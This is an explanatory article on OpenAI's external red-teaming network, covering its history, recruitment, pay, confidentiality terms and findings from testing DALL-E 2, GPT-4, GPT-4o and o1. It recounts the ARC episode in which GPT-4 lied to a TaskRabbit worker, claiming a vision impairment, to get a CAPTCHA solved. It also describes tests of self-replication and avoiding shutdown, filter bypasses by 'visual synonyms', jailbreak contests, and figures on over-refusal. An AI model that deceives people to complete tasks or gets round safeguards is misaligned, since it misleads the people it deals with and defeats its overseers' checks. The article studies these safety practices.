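# The OpenAI Red Teaming Network

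## How the network grew out of testing for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

The OpenAI Red Teaming Network is a standing group of outside experts whom OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, can call on to look for harms in its AI models and products. OpenAI pays members for this work, usually under an agreement that limits what they may reveal. It announced the network in September 2023 and invited applications from specialists in fields including chemistry, law, linguistics and child safety. By then, the company had used outside testers for about a year and a half, first on the image generator DALL-E 2 and then on the language model GPT-4.

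### Red teaming, system cards and snapshots

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers learn of the weaknesses first. In cybersecurity, a dedicated "red team" plays the attacker against an organization's defenses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* adopted a similar definition but acknowledged using the term more loosely, since some of the testing was a search for edge cases where the model fails, with nobody playing the attacker. OpenAI kept the term for simplicity and said it was working toward clearer language, partly to avoid "false assurances". Six months later, it used the term in the network's name. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red teaming as any structured use of people or AI to explore what risks a new system may pose.

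A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the model's risks, the tests run on it and the safeguards added. Safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs or outputs, and monitoring how people use it.

People who test a model before release generally work on snapshots, which are versions saved at some point in training, and the version the public gets may behave differently. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), an account by OpenAI staff of their own practice, describes the trade-off in testing early snapshots. Testers can see what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards, but their findings may be obsolete by the time the model ships.

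### DALL-E 2

OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments for the text generator GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex. Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues date the company's external red teaming to a later model, DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures. In February 2022, before releasing it, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Ahmad told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company had also consulted universities and civil society organizations before deployment. Their concerns included disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery involving children.

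The testers found that they could get past the defenses against sexually explicit pictures by using what Ahmad and colleagues call "visual synonyms," which use permitted words to describe something that would look like the forbidden image. OpenAI strengthened the defenses before deploying the system. The finding shows why a company might want outsiders for this work, since 23 people who think differently from a filter's designers will try phrasings the designers didn't think of.

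OpenAI also followed one of the testers' main suggestions for the release, which was to start with trusted users only. Vox reported that about 400 people had access at first, including employees, board members and hand-picked academics and artists, and that none of them could use the images commercially. With GPT-3, by contrast, vetted companies were already building products on the model while scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox in 2021 that testing and release had run in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

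DALL-E 2 did change, but OpenAI released it before solving every known problem. The company's own document on the model's risks included pictures of lawyers and flight attendants that followed gender and racial stereotypes. When researchers filtered sexual content out of the training data, the model produced fewer images of women in general as a side effect. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, defended the limited release to Vox by saying that much about a model's use is impossible to predict. He also said that some researchers wanted to release it because competitors were catching up.

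The preview began in April 2022. OpenAI later added a technique that made pictures of people more varied when the prompt didn't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI credited feedback from the preview with helping it improve its safety systems, so this work continued after the initial red teaming.

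### GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. It engaged more than 50. OpenAI drew them mainly from these fields:

- fairness, law, education, economics and healthcare
- chemistry, nuclear risks and biorisk, meaning the danger from harmful biological agents
- cybersecurity, disinformation and industry "trust and safety" work, which deals with abuse on online platforms
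- human-computer interaction, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend

OpenAI guessed where the worst risks lay, then had people test those areas repeatedly, adding safeguards between rounds. The experts focused on an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and later on some forerunners of the release version, because they found the raw model hard to steer toward the behavior they wanted to examine. OpenAI reports that it did its own adversarial testing of the release version on 10 March 2023, four days before launch. The outside experts' results therefore describe models closely related to the one the public received.

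Those results were mixed, and often less alarming than the topics suggest:

- **Weapons.** Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. Many of its answers were still too vague or too faulty to use, and longer answers had more errors. The testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.
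- **Cybersecurity.** GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It wrote convincing phishing messages once a tester supplied background on the target.
- **Propaganda.** The tests suggested that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, though invented facts made it less useful where reliability mattered.

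The weapons comparison is the most informative of these because it has a baseline. A model that recites public facts adds little danger if a search engine supplies them just as quickly. OpenAI concluded that the main risk came from GPT-4's ability to gather obscure public information and explain it to non-experts. The exercise did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for that purpose.

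### Who the GPT-4 testers were

OpenAI acknowledged that choosing the group for its research or experience in the risk areas had favored people with advanced degrees or industry careers. Most of the group had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought these backgrounds had probably affected how they interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also expected the selection to favor risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". OpenAI had also designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view.

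Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for her April 2023 article *OpenAI's red team*. They included academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, most in the United States and Europe. Some of their accounts support OpenAI's worry about how testers were selected. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, had tested for gender, racial and religious bias in English and Persian. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, said the model's tone toward him was at times discriminatory. A group without a Persian speaker or a Kenyan lawyer might well have missed both problems.

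In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI thanks 41 outside testers by name, including Pakzad and Gollo, and notes that taking part was "not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies. Nathan Labenz, who is also on the list, later published a critical account of the exercise.

### From an expert's prompt to a refusal

OpenAI published enough detail about one chemistry finding to trace it from the test to the safeguard. An expert wrote a prompt that indirectly asked for help making a dangerous chemical at home. The early version of GPT-4 complied (OpenAI redacted its answer). The company then collected more training data to improve how the model refused such requests. The version released on 14 March answered the same prompt with an apology and a refusal.

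In the training between those two replies, OpenAI used GPT-4 as its own grader. The grader received the model's reply, a written rubric and usually the prompt, then classified the reply as, for example, a plain refusal, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful, and also for answering requests known to be safe, since a model can learn to refuse too much. OpenAI added prompts written by its red teamers to the training set, which otherwise came mainly from users' requests.

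One prompt and two replies are weak evidence of a general effect, especially since OpenAI chose the card's examples by hand to illustrate particular problems. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, still worked on the released version. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure reflects all of the safety training, so it does not separately measure the outside experts' contribution.

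### Andrew White and the chemistry tools

Andrew White, then a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, gave the best-known account by a GPT-4 tester. He told the Financial Times that GPT-4, at his prompting, had proposed a substance that might work as a chemical weapon. He had connected the model to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He expected such tools to make chemists faster and more accurate, but saw a significant risk that some people would use them for dangerous work.

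OpenAI describes a similar test in the system card. An unnamed tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the literature, looking up molecules and checking what suppliers sold. The tester started with a leukemia drug as a harmless stand-in, and GPT-4, using the tools, found alternatives that were for sale. The tester also tried to order one. OpenAI reported "some friction" in the purchase but said it would need to look at more suppliers and countries before drawing conclusions.

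White's account may be compatible with OpenAI's statement that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, though the two seem to conflict. White described a suggestion from a model with tools attached, and suggesting a compound is much less than making it and showing that it works. The chemistry tests do show that a model's abilities depend on what people connect to it. OpenAI drew the same conclusion and argued for testing powerful AI systems in the setting where people will use them.

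### ARC and the CAPTCHA

As part of the GPT-4 campaign, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organization METR. ARC used its own methods to test whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks they tested included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves,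 gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

In one task that became famous, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

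The episode showed that GPT-4 could tell a plausible lie when the truth might have made it fail the task, and that a person could go along with it. It is stronger evidence about deception than about autonomy, because ARC had set the task and built the program around the model, and OpenAI's short description doesn't make clear how much people did by hand. A single illustrative case also doesn't show how often the model would behave this way, and GPT-4 failed at the larger goal that the task was part of.

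The negative result is also limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for the tasks, and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, both of which mattered for these tests. OpenAI had already released the model when it published its statement that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement".

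### The launch of the network

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to test their systems internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing. OpenAI announced its network two months later, on 19 September, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). The timing does not show that the commitments led to the network, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention them. It presents the network as the next step after DALL-E 2 and GPT-4.

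OpenAI's announcement, *Red Teaming Network*, called the network "a more formal effort". The main change was in recruitment. OpenAI had previously recruited testers before each major release. It would now keep a group of vetted testers and call on those with the right expertise at any stage of a model's or product's development, including after release. Some members might work as little as five hours a year. Members could also discuss methods and general findings with one another between campaigns, OpenAI's word for red teaming efforts with a set scope. OpenAI gave priority to applicants from a wide range of countries, which partly addressed the weakness it had admitted in the GPT-4 group.

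OpenAI credits Lama Ahmad in the GPT-4 report as lead of its program for expert red teaming and adversarial testing. Ahmad later presented the company's red teaming and the new network to outside experts at an OpenAI Forum event, *Red Teaming AI Systems & the Red Teaming Network*, and was the first author of the 2024 paper on external red teaming.

Even with a formal network, OpenAI would still decide whom to call on, for which model and when, and it did not promise to use the network before any particular release. It described the work as a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits", in which someone other than the developer sets the terms. ARC's work on GPT-4 had come closer to such an audit than the rest of the campaign because ARC brought its own tests, but OpenAI still decided which versions ARC could see.

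OpenAI reported two more red teaming campaigns that autumn. Its *GPT-4V System Card* (2023) covers expert red teaming of GPT-4's ability to interpret images, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) covers expert red teaming of a new image generator. There is no sign that network members took part in either campaign, and OpenAI was still taking applications to the network when the DALL-E 3 card came out on 3 October.

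## Who is recruited, what they are paid and what they may say

### Whom OpenAI wanted

OpenAI listed 26 fields in its September 2023 call for applicants but did not limit applicants to those fields. Some are academic disciplines, such as physics, psychology and anthropology. Others are kinds of harm, such as disinformation, or techniques that could cause harm, such as persuasion and steganography (hiding a message inside other content). The list included sociology, finance and biometrics, which had not been among the main fields of the GPT-4 testers.

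OpenAI looked for people with:

- proven expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including people from underrepresented groups
- homes in many different parts of the world
- fluency in more than one language

Applicants did not need technical skills or experience with AI. OpenAI wanted people with knowledge of other fields, such as child-protection workers who know how abusers operate.

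The call does not define a conflict of interest, and conflicts are hard to rule out in this work. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers often have research interests or other stakes, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage in research or business. The people who know most about a risk often have such stakes. Being paid by OpenAI also gives testers an interest that no selection rule can remove.

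OpenAI agrees the time commitment with each member, and it can be as little as five to ten hours a year. Some testers do much more. In Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, one person who tested GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, described working through five or six versions in three months. It is not known whether that person belonged to the network.

Joining does not guarantee work. OpenAI picks testers for each project according to who fits, and told applicants that it would emphasize new perspectives in later campaigns. A member may therefore test one model and not be asked to test the next. This brings in fresh ideas, but it may also leave few members who work on a model family long enough to notice when an old problem returns.

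Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI then wrote that it might open further rounds "in the near future". Its page still lists applications as closed, and there is no public sign that they have reopened.

### What the lists of testers reveal

OpenAI has not published the network's size or a full list of its members. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the network as part of the company's red teaming but gives no membership figure. For the o1 system card, OpenAI asked network members to compare GPT-4o with o1, a newer model.

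OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has the longest list of names, thanking 97 of the more than 100 outside testers who worked with OpenAI on that model. Together the testers spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The group looks broader than the one for GPT-4, but the number of countries does not show how many testers came from each, and a large majority could have been American.

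The testers' self-reported fields match the network's 26 fields exactly, in the same order. This suggests that OpenAI recruited at least partly through the network, or reused its application categories. But OpenAI does not mark which of the 97 listed testers were members.

OpenAI's list of testers is incomplete. It names three organizations: METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI. Sherwood News reports that another company, Haize Labs, also helped red team GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, confirmed that OpenAI had paid the company for red teaming.

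OpenAI evidently calls some testers back. Of the 14 GPT-4 testers whom Murgia listed in the Financial Times, one, Sara Kingsley, is also on the list of GPT-4o testers. Torin van den Bulk, another GPT-4o tester, works for the security company ControlPlane. ControlPlane's *OpenAI Red Teaming* credits van den Bulk with testing three more OpenAI products (Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research) and links to the network's page, but doesn't explicitly say that van den Bulk is a member. Two cases are too few to show how often OpenAI calls testers back.

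### Pay

OpenAI pays members for the time they spend on red teaming projects. It has published no rate, and its call mentions no retainer for months when a member has no project.

The best available pay figure comes from GPT-4 testing done before the network existed. Most of the testers whom Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour, according to several of them. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and so would have earned $1,000 to $4,000. If OpenAI kept that rate, a network member who worked five to ten hours in a year would earn $500 to $1,000. Few experts would depend on such a sum, so the fee alone gives them little reason to be lenient with the company. Early access to new models and the hope of another invitation may matter more to them.

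Some testers decline payment, Sherwood News reports. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company also offers compensation to all organizations that assess its models, as money or as subsidized use of the models, and some decline it on principle. OpenAI states that payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI's bug bounty for biological risks pays only for results, whereas network members are paid even if they find nothing. To earn the full reward, a participant has to find a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) defines as one prompt that gets the model to answer all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a standing private program and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000, with smaller awards possible for partial success.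 OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excluded jailbreaks when it launched in March 2026, and OpenAI directed researchers to its private campaigns instead.

### The Sora protest

The best-known complaint about unpaid testing came from artists, none of whom is known to have been in the network. On 26 November 2024, a group with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put a tool online that let anyone use Sora. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, noted that the group had shared only access to Sora, and that leaking the model itself would have been far more serious. OpenAI cut off access after about three hours. By then, people had made 217 videos, according to Jake Elwes, one of the artists behind the protest, in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024).

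In their open letter, the artists wrote that OpenAI had invited them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". OpenAI offered about 300 artists free access to Sora. The artists complained that hundreds of them were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while only a few, chosen through a competition, would have their films screened. They also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. They concluded that the program was mainly about publicity, and that OpenAI was using them to show that Sora was good for art. They did not object to AI as an artistic tool.

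An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that taking part was "voluntary, with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The spokesperson said the company had been glad to give the artists free access and would continue to support them through grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) adds that OpenAI asked the artists only to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development.

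The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI said that hundreds of artists helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first, so it benefited from their help even though no individual artist had to provide any. Pay would probably not have been an issue under the network's terms, because OpenAI promises to compensate members for any red teaming project.

That difference suggests the artists belonged to a separate program, although they called themselves red teamers. None of the artists who signed by name is among the testers OpenAI named for GPT-4o. Since some signatories were anonymous and the network's membership is not public, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out an overlap. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* also lists external red teaming as part of the product's safety work, so the artists may not have been its only outside testers.

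### What network members may publish

OpenAI told applicants that membership "won't restrict you from publishing your research or pursuing other opportunities", but warned that red teaming projects are often subject to non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. A linguist in the network can therefore keep publishing papers on dialects or publicly available AI models, but can't count on publishing what they found in an unreleased model while working for OpenAI.

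The page is inconsistent about how much work NDAs cover. In the main text they "often" apply, but in the answers to applicants' questions they cover all work done as part of the network. OpenAI adds there that it has published many red teaming findings in system cards and blog posts. OpenAI thus chooses which of the members' findings become public.

The NDA is not public, so outsiders can't tell how long it lasts or whether members may ask permission to publish. Testers' dealings with reporters give a few clues, though none of these testers is known to have spoken as a network member. The GPT-4 testers in Murgia's article described their findings under their own names a month after the model's release. Two of the four testers who later spoke to Sherwood News asked for anonymity because of their NDAs.

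Participants in OpenAI's bio bug bounty sign an NDA that, under the April 2026 terms, covers all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. The Network's call for applicants included no such list, so applicants could not tell from it whether their own NDA would be narrower.

### The contract excerpts of November 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with third parties that assess its models before release. The excerpts show how the company words its terms for outsiders who see a model early, but they are not from the network's contract. In the same post, OpenAI treats red teaming as a separate activity.

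Two of the excerpts call the outside party a "Supplier". A supplier may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. It must also leave out confidential information unless OpenAI gives written permission in advance. Confidential information includes any model, including any snapshot, that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, as well as the model's outputs and any work the supplier produced using it. The terms of the agreement are also confidential.

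The remaining excerpt uses the term "Researcher" for the outside party, seems to come from a different agreement, and has more generous terms. Confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers can publish earlier in non-commercial work if OpenAI approves in writing, or if the results come from a version that the general public can use.

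Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in a snapshot in March 2026, and OpenAI never releases that snapshot. Under the supplier terms, the snapshot remains a non-public model, so the tester must keep the jailbreak and the model's replies secret until OpenAI agrees in writing to their disclosure. The excerpts give no end date for this duty. If the tester also got the jailbreak to work on the released model, that result would not come from a non-public model, but the tester would still need OpenAI's approval to disclose anything produced under the contract.

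Under the researcher terms, the tester could publish the snapshot result without approval in March 2028 at the earliest, provided that it contained no trade secret. The tester could publish a result from the released model immediately in a non-commercial paper. The two years run from the "disclosure" of the information, and it is unclear how that applies to a flaw that the tester discovered and OpenAI did not disclose. By the end of the two years, OpenAI would probably have replaced the model, and the public would have used it without knowing about the test.

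### How the approval right has worked

METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluation team, gave a rare account of such a review when it assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check for confidential material and not interfere with its judgments about risk. It reported that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that it was free to publish anything that relied only on access that had since become public.

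METR nonetheless warned readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and so asked them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that these redactions had not affected the conclusions either.

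These accounts are good evidence that OpenAI used its power lightly in two cases, but weaker evidence of how it treats individual testers. METR has a public reputation and can tell its readers that a review took place, while a single expert with a few hours of paid work has much less leverage if OpenAI refuses permission.

### Why OpenAI wants secrecy

One reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. Ahmad and colleagues point out that exposing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse a model sooner, and they recommend strict control of such information. Another reason is to protect trade secrets. OpenAI argues that NDAs let it share material that outsiders would not otherwise see, sometimes including models that answer any request, however harmful. It also checks assessors' publications for factual accuracy. METR accepts part of this argument and considers it very reasonable for developers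 to check that a report does not reveal sensitive intellectual property.

But these reasons support a narrower power than the one in the excerpts. OpenAI can ask for a delay in publishing a dangerous jailbreak, or for the removal of the working prompt. It can have a trade secret cut from a report and answer a factual error in public. OpenAI can do all of this without a right to stop an assessor from concluding that a model is unsafe.

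The objection is that OpenAI controls what the public learns about tests of its own models. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red Teaming Challenge Reveals* asks for a more detailed transparency report on what happens to red team findings after testers submit them. Without one, readers of a system card can't tell which problems OpenAI left out. The GPT-4 card did reveal a lot, including step-by-step advice on money laundering and other ugly output from an early version of the model. Sherwood News credited OpenAI for that candor but found that its next two model releases came with less detail about bad behavior.

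## OpenAI's case: how the testing works and what it has found

OpenAI decides which findings become public, but it has described its methods in some detail. The fullest account is the November 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, who give four reasons for bringing in outsiders:

- They find risks that the company had not anticipated.
- They try to get past safeguards, so that OpenAI can strengthen them before release.
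- They supply knowledge that staff may lack, for example of medicine, law or regional politics.
- They give an independent view, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

The argument is strongest when a model can do something new. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. When OpenAI first lets a model speak or run code, nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would contain, and people who explore the model freely can help work that out. The testers' expertise also matters. Scientists assessed how well o1 could write protocols for biology experiments, and someone who had never worked in a lab would struggle to tell a workable protocol from one that only sounds plausible.

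The claim of independence is weaker, since OpenAI picks the testers and usually pays them. Ahmad and colleagues don't present red teaming as sufficient. They want developers to combine it with risk thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find.

### From a list of risks to a repeatable test

OpenAI staff have seen the early test results, so they draw up a campaign's first list of risks and choose testers to match. For each risk, they try to identify who could be harmed, how and by whom. In cybersecurity, for example, they might ask whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. Testers can then add to the list. Priorities vary by model. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI cared more about experience with misleading images and biased depictions than about the scientific and security expertise it had sought for GPT-4.

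OpenAI also decides which version the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access:

| What testers see | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot without safeguards | Reveals new abilities early enough to influence later training | Hard to use, and may understate what the finished model can do |
| Snapshot with some safeguards | Allows tests of the model's refusals | Less safe than the product OpenAI plans to release |
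| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Allows tests of filters as well as refusals | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the public product |
| Released product | Includes every safeguard, under real conditions | Users have access before testers report anything |

If a tester gets a recipe for a poison from a snapshot without safeguards, OpenAI learns that the model can produce one, but not whether a member of the public could get it from ChatGPT. Testing the released product would answer that question, but by then the public could try the same thing. Testers may therefore see several versions of the model during one campaign.

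Testers also receive instructions. For exploratory work, these may do little more than describe the model and let testers try anything. For structured work, OpenAI specifies the risks to test, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format for results. Testers may use an API, which lets their own programs send prompts in bulk, or the ordinary ChatGPT app, which shows what users will experience. OpenAI has also used special platforms that display several answers side by side.

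Testers write up each finding, usually with the prompt and the reply, the type of risk, and a severity rating with reasons. OpenAI then checks whether one of its policies covers the example and whether the reply broke that policy. If no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or to change how the model behaves. OpenAI has the final say on what is acceptable, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers may disagree.

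The last step is to turn findings into automated tests. During the DALL-E 3 campaign, testers found gaps in the safeguards against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts modeled on the testers' prompts. In the product, a language model passes each user's request to the image generator. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether this language model had refused or adequately rewritten each bad prompt.

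OpenAI can rerun such a test quickly and cheaply on later versions, whereas a human campaign is slow and expensive. Ahmad and colleagues therefore consider it critical to turn findings into tests. A finding then stays useful after the version it came from is replaced, though a test built from one known problem will mostly catch variations on that problem.

### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

The GPT-4o campaign shows the whole process. More than 100 testers worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024. Ten people tested early snapshots of the model, 30 tested snapshots with the first safeguards, and 65 tested later ones. In the final phase, 65 testers talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app. These groups total 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

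The testers found that, on rare occasions, the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. A test that scored only the transcript would have missed this, because the words could be ordinary. The same ability could help a fraudster impersonate someone.

OpenAI responded by training the model on examples that used only approved voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts off the reply if the voice doesn't match.

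In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI judged the remaining risk minimal, though it acknowledged that the model still had the weakness and that the system might cut off too many conversations in languages other than English. The perfect detection rate was measured on OpenAI's own collection of clips, and real users will produce sounds that the collection lacks.

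This is the best documented success for OpenAI's approach, because the discovery, the safeguard and the test are all public. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the recordings also helped OpenAI build tests of whether the model worked equally well for different speakers, because the testers had a range of voices and accents. It is not known whether network members made the voice discovery.

### The network compares o1 with GPT-4o

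The o1 system card of December 2024 describes an experiment with members of the network (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI asked them to hold free-form conversations with GPT-4o and o1 at the same time. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons at length before it answers. The interface showed a reply from each model but hid which was which. Members chose topics based on their own expertise, then rated model A as less safe, model B as less safe, or both as equally safe, or answered "unknown".

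Members rated o1 safer in 59.75% of the conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, with ties in the remaining 11.76%.

These figures show that when a member considered at least one reply in a conversation unsafe, GPT-4o's reply was usually the worse one. They do not show how often either model is unsafe, because OpenAI counted only those conversations and the members were trying to elicit unsafe replies.

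OpenAI also describes the ratings as subjective. One expert may prefer a long answer full of warnings, while another may prefer a flat refusal. OpenAI does not report how often members agreed.

It also does not give the number of raters or conversations. The card acknowledges 45 individual red teamers, including Andrew White and Sara Kingsley, who had both tested GPT-4, but does not show which of them took part in this comparison. If each conversation counted once, the smallest total that would produce all three percentages is 323 conversations, split into 193, 92 and 38. With that many, the margin of error on o1's share would be about five percentage points, so its lead would be unlikely to be due to chance. The margin would be wider if a few members had produced most of the conversations.

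OpenAI learned more from the cases that o1 lost. Reviewers found four patterns:

- o1 gave more detail by default, which made its answers to dangerous requests worse.
- It engaged more deeply with risky but legal questions, such as how to attach a rope for rock climbing, where a user might rely on it too much.
- Some of its refusals were curt and left out explanations or sources of help.
- On some health questions, it resisted taking a person's traits into account, even where they were relevant to a good answer.

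The last pattern came from OpenAI's own policies. Members thought a reply that followed the policies could be the less safe one. An automated grader that applied those policies would have marked that reply as correct.

### Why a public contest gave a different answer

The same card reports a contest on the Gray Swan Arena, a site where people compete to jailbreak AI models. OpenAI tested three kinds of attack, and the shares that succeeded were:

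| Attack | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text (violence and self-harm) | 6% | about 3.5% |
| The same harms, using an image and text | 5% | about 4% |
| Malicious code | 5% | about 6% |

Contestants jailbroke o1 slightly more often on violence and self-harm, although network members had rated it the safer model overall. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts, and differences this small could be partly noise.

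Both results can be right because they measure different things. In the network's test, people compared two replies on any topic they liked, and OpenAI discarded conversations where nothing seemed unsafe. The contest figure is a share of all submitted attacks in a few set categories. Software judged the attacks, and for violence and self-harm an attack counted as successful only if OpenAI's moderation tool gave the reply a high enough score.

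People comparing replies would usually prefer a model that refuses more often, even if it writes a longer and more explicit answer when an attack gets through, but software that counts only severe replies could flag that model more. OpenAI's review of the contest data found this pattern in o1, whose longer and more detailed replies were more likely to count as severe once someone had got past its refusals.

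A second contest reversed the order of the two models. In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) reports average attack success rates of 1.9% against o1 and 4.0% against GPT-4o. This contest covered illicit advice, extremism, political persuasion and self-harm. An attack succeeded only if a classifier found that the reply contained complete, usable steps or other harmful content, so triggering the moderation tool was not enough. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which harms a contest includes and how it defines success.

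### The comparisons after o1

For o3-mini, OpenAI repeated the side-by-side comparison with three models and better controls. The tester who wrote each conversation rated it, as did other testers and an outside data-labeling company. Testers rated o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 73.3% of comparisons in their own conversations. Other testers did so in 83.1% of comparisons, and the outside company in 82.4%. All three groups saw almost no difference between o3-mini and o1.

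The agreement makes it less likely that the o1 result came from a few members' tastes. But the "safer" ratings partly reflected how often each model refused. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the testers' requests, o3-mini 56% and o1 63.5%, and OpenAI notes that some of those requests did not deserve a refusal.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. One outside tester used it to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also ran a testing campaign on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. Testers ranked deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of comparisons. They ranked it slightly less safe than o3-mini, with deep research judged safer in 45.4% of comparisons.

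OpenAI then converted these conversations into an automated test, and the models' ranking changed. Deep research gave safe answers 67% of the time and o3-mini 61%. The testers had compared whole replies, while the software checked each reply against a rule. An automated test that reuses the testers' prompts may therefore not reproduce their judgment.

The o1 card is the latest in which OpenAI is known to credit the network with a particular test. The red teaming sections of the o3-mini and deep research cards refer only to "red teamers", so network members may have taken part in both campaigns. OpenAI's 2025 report to the G7 process still mentioned the network. The network may still be open, but because OpenAI has been silent about it since then, outsiders can't attribute any later finding to it.

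GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a much larger testing campaign. According to OpenAI figures quoted by CyberScoop, more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours on it, or about 22 hours each. Priorities included violent attack planning, bioweapons, reliable jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the total was about 5,000 hours. The two numbers may cover different sets of campaigns, but neither outlet explains the gap.

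### Specialist firms and automated attackers

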